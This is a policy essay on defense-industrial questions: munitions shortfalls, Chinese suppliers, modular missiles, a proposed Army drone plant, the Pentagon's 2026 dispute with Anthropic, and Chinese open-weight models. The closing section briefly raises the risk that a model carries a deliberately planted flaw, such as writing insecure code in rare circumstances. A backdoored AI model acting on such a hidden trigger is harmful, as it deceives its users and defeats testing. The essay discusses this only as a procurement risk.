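In 2026 Schadlow turned to munitions, which the United States used heavily in its war with Iran. JINSA, a Washington group that favors a strong military and close ties with Israel, published *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026), which compares the stocks left in July with an estimate of what the national defense strategy requires.

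| Weapon | In stock | Estimated need | Share of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 (Patriot interceptor) | 1,100 | 4,200 | 26% |
| THAAD (interceptor for ballistic missiles) | 184 | 700 | 26% |
| Tomahawk (cruise missile) | 2,250 | 2,975 | 76% |
| JASSM-ER (air-launched cruise missile) | 1,500 | 3,850 | 39% |

JINSA calls all four stocks "small fractions" of the need, which is fair for the interceptors but not for the Tomahawk. The needs are also much less certain than the stocks, because they depend on assumptions about which wars the country must be ready to fight.

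The Pentagon is trying to buy far more munitions. According to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, the Army and Navy raised their request for the newest Patriot interceptors from 341 in fiscal year 2026 to 3,203 in 2027, nearly six years of output at the 2024 rate of 46 a month. Schneider and Deptula, in *America's Systemic Munitions Shortfall*, report a seven-year, $22.9 billion contract to raise Tomahawk production from roughly 60 missiles a year to more than 1,000. Factories and their suppliers will have to expand greatly to fill these orders.

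In August 2026 the publication First Breakfast asked experts how they would fix the bottleneck. Schadlow and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who is also at Hudson, gave separate answers in *Getting Creative About the Munitions Crisis*. Gallagher says the Pentagon has lost over $125 billion in a decade because it must return unspent funds to the Treasury. He would instead put unspent funds in a special fund for munitions and other priorities.

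Schadlow would begin by finding out what earlier funding achieved. Her example is energetics, the explosives, propellants and related chemicals in munitions. In 2024 the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to award $192.5 million to seven companies to expand American production of 22 chemicals for defense systems. She asks which projects delivered the capacity they promised, and why the others did not. Officials need the answers before they spend the money Gallagher proposes, because a missile factory cannot use a larger budget to build more missiles if its supplier of propellant chemicals never opened its new plant.

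Some critics doubt that production is the main problem. Hartung (2026), in *The Real Reason There's a Munitions Shortage*, blames "runaway arms sales and reckless military intervention" and would cut back on both instead of expanding production. The Iran war was a choice and used up scarce missiles, but Thompson (2026), in *The US Munitions Crisis Goes Back Further than Iran*, says it exposed and accelerated an existing shortage. Thompson, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, does not think higher budgets and production targets will solve the shortage either.

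The amount of production needed depends on strategy. Schadlow wants forces that can fight in several regions, which takes very large stocks, while Hartung wants the country to fight less and sell fewer weapons. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* (2026) concedes that a war over Taiwan could exhaust American stocks much faster than renewed fighting with Iran would, but argues that Chinese leaders will weigh broader factors before deciding to attack. It still recommends faster production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* adds that the Pentagon should also rethink what it buys, since it is firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at $50,000 drones.

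### Replacing Chinese suppliers

Schadlow's August 2026 report with the researcher Michael Dressler describes how the Pentagon is trying to find new suppliers and remove Chinese ones. The blacklist that Altana used now has 188 companies, 55 more than in 2025. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to buy from them directly. On June 30, 2027, the ban will extend to goods that contain their products.

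The extended ban exempts "components", but the Pentagon has not yet explained what that covers. On a broad reading, a Chinese magnet inside an American motor would be exempt, and the ban would not address the kind of dependence that worries Schadlow most. On a narrow reading, contractors would have to trace suppliers they have never dealt with. In a 2021 Deloitte survey, only 15 percent of chief procurement officers had visibility beyond their direct suppliers.

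The Pentagon's new Office of Industrial Base Growth runs a website called LYNX that helps small and commercial companies find defense contracts. Manufacturers can also use the site to register interest in a reserve network, whose members would agree to switch part of their production to military goods in an emergency. Congress authorized a $131 million pilot for the network. One machine-shop owner in the report says that small shops typically use only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, so the government may have plenty of spare capacity to draw on without paying for idle weapons factories. But a reserve factory that needs Chinese parts would be little help if China stopped selling them.

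Schadlow and Dressler view the office favorably and rely heavily on conversations with its director. They say it plans to judge itself by the quality of contracts and the growth of suppliers, and no longer mainly by the number of companies it introduces to defense work. They have no results to report yet, so by the standard of Schadlow's own DPA memo, it is too early to call the program a success.

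### Government share purchases

In 2025 the Trump administration went beyond loans and grants and took stakes in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and in the chipmaker Intel. Supporters can say that taxpayers share in the profits if a company succeeds. But the government also becomes a part owner of a company it regulates and buys from, and it may hesitate to abandon a failing investment or give contracts to a competitor.

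Schadlow does not appear to have taken a public position on these purchases. The DPA memo does not advise for or against buying shares. At the 2025 supply-chain panel, Doshi and the supply-chain executive Cameron Johnson both spoke well of the MP Materials deal, but Schadlow did not comment on it. She has moderated a Hudson Institute panel on the Pentagon's financial tools and interviewed the official in charge of industrial base policy, but her questions are not evidence of her own views.

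Her writing supports part of the MP Materials deal. The agreement guaranteed a minimum price over a long term, which works much like the purchase commitments she favors. The government could have offered the guarantee without becoming a shareholder.

### The case against industrial policy

Opponents of industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries, doubt that officials can tell which companies deserve support. They also expect companies to lobby for money whether or not the country needs their products. Schadlow's own history of the Defense Production Act contains good evidence for these concerns. Officials used the law to speed up an Alaskan oil pipeline, supply natural gas to California during a crisis that she blames on bad management, develop biofuel for the Navy and expand production of solar panels. She warns that without a clear plan the law could become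 one more program that "benefits particular companies without actually strengthening the defense industrial base".

She would limit support to real military needs, but she does not apply that limit consistently. In 2024 she listed solar cells among the strategic goods in which Chinese imports crowd out American producers. In the 2025 memo, she contrasted solar panels with purposes "more directly tied to national defense". She could reasonably favor tariffs for solar companies and reserve DPA money for weapons suppliers. But an official who had read only the 2024 essay might well have approved the solar grants.

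Cost is the other difficulty. Johnson told the panel that more than a hundred American factories opened to make masks and other protective equipment during the pandemic, and that four were left. Hospitals and other buyers would not pay more for American products, even after people had died because of shortages. He concluded that the country was probably unwilling to pay to bring production home.

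Schadlow replied that cost was only part of the problem, and that people also disagree about whether private companies or the government should lead. She thought officials had neglected what young companies most often ask for, which is that the government buy what it promised to buy. Purchase commitments might well have kept some of the mask factories open, but only for as long as the government kept paying. Like insurance, this kind of support means paying every year for capacity the country hopes not to need, and the country has to decide how much is worth the price. Schadlow told the panel that Washington had not yet agreed on how much to produce at home, in which industries, or how to tell whether dependence had fallen.

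## Private companies, military technology and artificial intelligence

Schadlow would rather have the government buy from private companies than own factories, because she thinks those companies are one of America's main advantages over its rivals. In two 2025 articles for the trade publication Breaking Defense, one on missiles and one on drones, she argued that the military uses this advantage badly. Neither article mentions artificial intelligence, and she has published little about it elsewhere, although the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies now pose some of the hardest questions for her approach.

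### Building missiles in commercial factories

The Pentagon spent close to $30 billion on missiles and munitions in 2024, yet its stocks of the most important ones were low. In *Exploit America's Commercial Strengths to Mobilize Weapons Production* (March 2025), Clark, Patt and Schadlow blame how the United States designs weapons. Engineers aim for the best possible performance, so a missile contains many custom parts, some of them obsolete, that few suppliers make. Those suppliers cannot raise output quickly in a war. Large stockpiles only partly solve the problem, because enemies may learn to defeat a missile while it sits in storage.

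Under their alternative, the Pentagon would order weapons designed in sections that engineers can replace separately, and would use ordinary commercial parts where it could. Contract manufacturers, which assemble products for other companies, could then build them. This American industry has revenues of over $85 billion a year, and the same workers and machines can make computers one month and dialysis machines the next. A military depot would add the warhead and any classified software at the end.

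Clark and colleagues call cruise missiles "essentially computers with warheads" and want the military to update its weapons' software as enemies find countermeasures. They cite the Houthis, who have used drones based on commercial models to help their home-built missiles get past ships' defenses. They also cite the Second World War, when American commercial manufacturers turned to military production while Germany struggled to mass-produce its specialized weapons.

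The proposal is most convincing for electronics and software, which the three authors say account for most of a modern weapon's cost. But a shortage of one cheap part can delay an expensive missile. A factory that assembles medical devices cannot make rocket propellant, so commercial assembly would do little about the shortage of energetics that Schadlow wrote about in 2026. Commercial electronics also often contain Chinese parts, and buying more of them could increase the dependence on China that she wants to end. The three authors sensibly present the new weapons as a complement to existing ones, since a cheap modular missile may not be able to replace a Patriot interceptor.

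### The Army's drone factory

In November 2025 Congress was considering a plan called SkyFoundry, under which the Army would oversee a government-owned plant able to produce up to one million small drones. Schadlow, in *Commercial innovation, not government production, will win the drone war*, called the plan a mistake for four reasons:

- It conflicts with the Trump administration's policy of reviving manufacturing through private companies.
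- It could cut soldiers off from the improvements that dozens of American drone companies are making.
- An Army plant would take scarce motors, magnets and electronics away from those companies.
- The government's existing arsenals and depots are in poor shape, with a maintenance and modernization backlog of roughly $3 billion by some estimates.

She would keep the parts of the plan in which the Army collects lessons from recent wars, works with companies to find gaps, and lets them test prototypes at government sites. But she thinks the Army should get the drones themselves by promising to buy them from private manufacturers.

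Her second reason is the strongest, and Ukraine provides some evidence for it. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, entrepreneurs and officers, credits a "commercial-first" market that has its own part of the defense budget. It recommends that the United States make room for similar competition, but concedes that the Ukrainian case is not conclusive.

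The other reasons are weaker. A factory could work well even though it departs from the administration's policy. A new plant would start with new machinery, although the Army might later neglect it as it has neglected its depots. Private companies would need as many motors as the Army to build a million drones. Ukraine's commercial market did not solve this supply problem. According to RUSI, a British defense think tank, many parts in Ukrainian drones come from China, and Chinese export restrictions have severely strained production.

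Supporters of a government plant can argue that it does not need to make a profit, so it could stay open between wars, when private companies would close or switch to other products. The Army would also own the design and could give it to several factories at once. Washington set up the existing arsenals and depots for a similar purpose, to ensure the country could mobilize. American Security Project's *The Pentagon Needs its Own Drone Strategy, Not Ukraine's* supports part of this case, arguing that Russia's top-down way of standardizing and scaling up battlefield innovations suits America's mature defense industry better than Ukraine's decentralized one. But private companies can also build to a standard design, so standardization does not require a government factory.

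The choice depends largely on how fast drones change. If a design lasts only a few months before the enemy adapts, the Army would be unwise to equip a large plant to build it. If the Army mainly needs huge numbers of simple drones, steady production matters more than the latest features. Congress could also mix the two approaches, as the Army does in Scranton, Pennsylvania, where a private contractor makes artillery shells in a government-owned plant.

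Schadlow accepts that the government may have to pay for factories as well as weapons. In a 2026 article, she and the investor Mislav Tolusic, managing partner of Marlinspike, argue that Congress is used to buying ships and planes but should buy industrial capacity too. If taxpayers fund that capacity, Schadlow's remaining disagreement with SkyFoundry's supporters is mostly about who should own and run it.

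### Her role at Skydio

In June 2024 the American drone maker Skydio named Schadlow a founding member of its National Security Advisory Board, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2024). Skydio's *National Security Advisory Board* page lists her as a member. Skydio sells drones to the US military and could lose orders to an Army plant.

The drone article only partly disclosed Schadlow's connection to Skydio. Its author note in Breaking Defense describes her as "a strategic advisor for a US drone company" but does not name Skydio, and the Hudson Institute republished the article without the note. Both versions carry a photograph of a Skydio drone, so readers had good reason to want the company's name. Readers weighing her argument should know about the connection, though the argument may still be right and is consistent with what she says about missiles.

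### What she has said about AI

Schadlow's 2021 article touched on AI research and surveillance, but she has not followed it with a detailed argument about AI. *Dr. Nadia Schadlow in the News*, a page by the National Security Institute, a George Mason University center she advises, lists 14 of her articles from March 2024 to June 2026. None has AI, chips or export controls in its title.

The same list shows that Communications Today quoted her in a February 2026 story about the Pentagon's standoff with the AI company Anthropic. In November 2025 she spoke with Anthony Vinci, a former intelligence official, about AI and espionage. Neither substitutes for an argument under her own name about how the government should regulate AI, buy it or control its export.

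She also advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. The group's many reports on these subjects are not statements of her views, so her position on most AI questions is unknown. But her writing on industry contains principles that apply to AI companies, and the Anthropic dispute is a difficult test of them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

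Anthropic makes the AI model Claude. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), in late 2024 the company became the first major AI lab to strike a deal for work on classified military networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. The military used Claude to analyze intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. Anthropic ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that attack targets without human intervention.

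According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Pentagon originally agreed to these limits. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic allow use for "all lawful purposes" instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current AI systems were not reliable enough to control weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say.

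Each side also had doubts about how the other would act in an emergency. A defense official told reporters that Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei answered, in effect, that officials could call and the two sides would work it out. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to missile defense uses.

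On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to back down on its AI safeguards. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports two possible penalties: ending the relationship and labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make the company adapt Claude to military requirements. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the military to use and too important to do without.

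Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, dates the Pentagon's formal notice of the label to March 4 and describes the move as unprecedented against an American company. The label, which the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, in effect bars defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

### Could the government have used the DPA?

It is unclear whether the DPA would have worked. The Pentagon routinely uses the act to put its orders first, but the government has barely used the act's broader power to allocate goods and services since the Korean War. Lawfare notes that the legal question depends on what the government demands. Officials might order Anthropic to supply the existing Claude without the two contractual limits. An order to build a different version of Claude would go further, because it would tell the company what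 to make as well as whom to serve first.

Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, senior Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees the Defense Production Act, also objected. They wrote in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the law to mobilize the country's resources in emergencies.

Schadlow's 2025 memo on the act does not discuss this kind of order, but it suggests caution. She quotes former senator Phil Gramm, who called the DPA "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". Under the test she proposes, a project must add needed production or protect a vital supply. Forcing Anthropic to drop its limits would have added no production, but an official could argue that it would have protected a supply, since the military already relied on Claude. Her test therefore does not clearly rule the order out.

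### Two court rulings

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite results. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation before her. She found that the Pentagon's actions were "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment" (quoted in CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*) and that Anthropic had not received the process the Fifth Amendment requires. A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, although Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was not entirely united on the company.

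On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood as of mid-November.

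Seventeen former officials from both parties supported that request. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that they argued the security rationale was a pretext, noting that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before formally justifying it. They warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" because no other court can review such designations. Some conservatives shared the concern. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticized officials for making "flimsy allegations" against businesses.

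### Who should set the limits?

Two of Schadlow's principles lead to different conclusions here. She believes nation-states are the foundation of legitimate authority, which supports Michael's claim that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight. But she also wants the military to attract more commercial companies, and a start-up may decide to sell only to civilian customers if it sees the Pentagon blacklist a supplier over contract terms.

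The principles conflict less if use and sale are treated as separate questions. The government can insist on deciding how it uses what it buys, and a company can refuse to sell on those terms. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, recommended roughly this when he said the solution was to cancel the contract. The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude. By late February, officials said, other leading AI companies had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and xAI had signed a deal for classified systems. Replacing Claude would still have been costly because it was already in use across the department.

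The Pentagon nevertheless had reason to worry about relying on AI companies. A company that makes artillery shells has no control over them after delivery, but an AI company may be able to change its model, restrict it or stop providing it. The weapons that Clark, Patt and Schadlow recommend raise the same problem to some degree, because the software updates that help a missile keep up with the enemy also make the military dependent on whoever writes them.

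Their article also contains part of a solution. If the Pentagon designed its systems so that it could swap AI models, as engineers would swap the sections of a modular missile, no single company's limits on use could stop an operation for long. The Pentagon could also settle those limits before it depended on a company's product. It could then reserve compulsion for a real emergency in which only one company could supply something essential. In February 2026, the Pentagon had not shown that it faced such an emergency.

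### Comparison with Jake Sullivan

One of the 17 former officials was Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser. He has addressed AI and chips much more directly than Schadlow has. In a September 2022 speech, he said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month, the administration restricted sales to China of those chips and the machines that make them. Sullivan wrote about technological competition again in a 2026 essay, *The Tech High Ground*.

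Sullivan's 2022 goal of a large lead over China is close to Schadlow's idea of overmatch, but the two emphasize different ways of getting that lead. Sullivan's best-known policy kept American technology out of China, while Schadlow writes mostly about keeping Chinese goods out of American supply chains and rebuilding production at home.

The two approaches depend on each other. Washington will find it easier to maintain limits on chip sales if China can no longer use magnets as leverage, as it did in 2025, so Schadlow's program could make Sullivan's more durable. But rebuilding industry does not determine which chips American companies should be allowed to sell, and she has not set out a position on that.

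### Chinese AI models

Schadlow has not extended her argument about Chinese supplies to AI models, but American companies' use of Chinese models is an obvious case to test it on. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American adoption of these models a security risk. According to "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen", The Record's article on their report, American companies choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The report names Airbnb and DoorDash among the users.

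The first step of Schadlow's argument fits this case fairly well. A free Chinese model can take customers from American developers, much as subsidized magnets take them from American factories. The second step, in which weapons makers come to rely on the Chinese product, could follow if defense contractors build the models into their software.

The third step mostly fails because Beijing cannot recall weights that an American company has already downloaded, as it can stop a shipment of magnets. If Chinese developers stopped releasing new versions, the old ones would gradually fall behind but keep working. In that respect, a downloaded Chinese model gives its supplier less leverage than a closed American one, whose developer can change the terms or end the service.

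The danger is that an AI model might contain a flaw its developer put there deliberately, such as a tendency to write insecure code in rare circumstances. Testers could easily miss such a flaw, whereas a buyer can test whether a magnet works. The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years. A stockpile would help against a cutoff of magnets, but not against a hidden flaw in a model.

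The chairs recommend building up American open models and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban limited to sensitive uses fits the risk better than a general tariff would, since most of these models are free to download. Schadlow's favorite tool, the purchase commitment, would need adapting because the government cannot guarantee a price for each copy of something that developers give away. It could instead pay for the research and computing needed to train an American model, or promise to buy services from the companies that run it. An American open-weight model would also let the Pentagon keep a working copy on its own computers, whatever its developer later decided.
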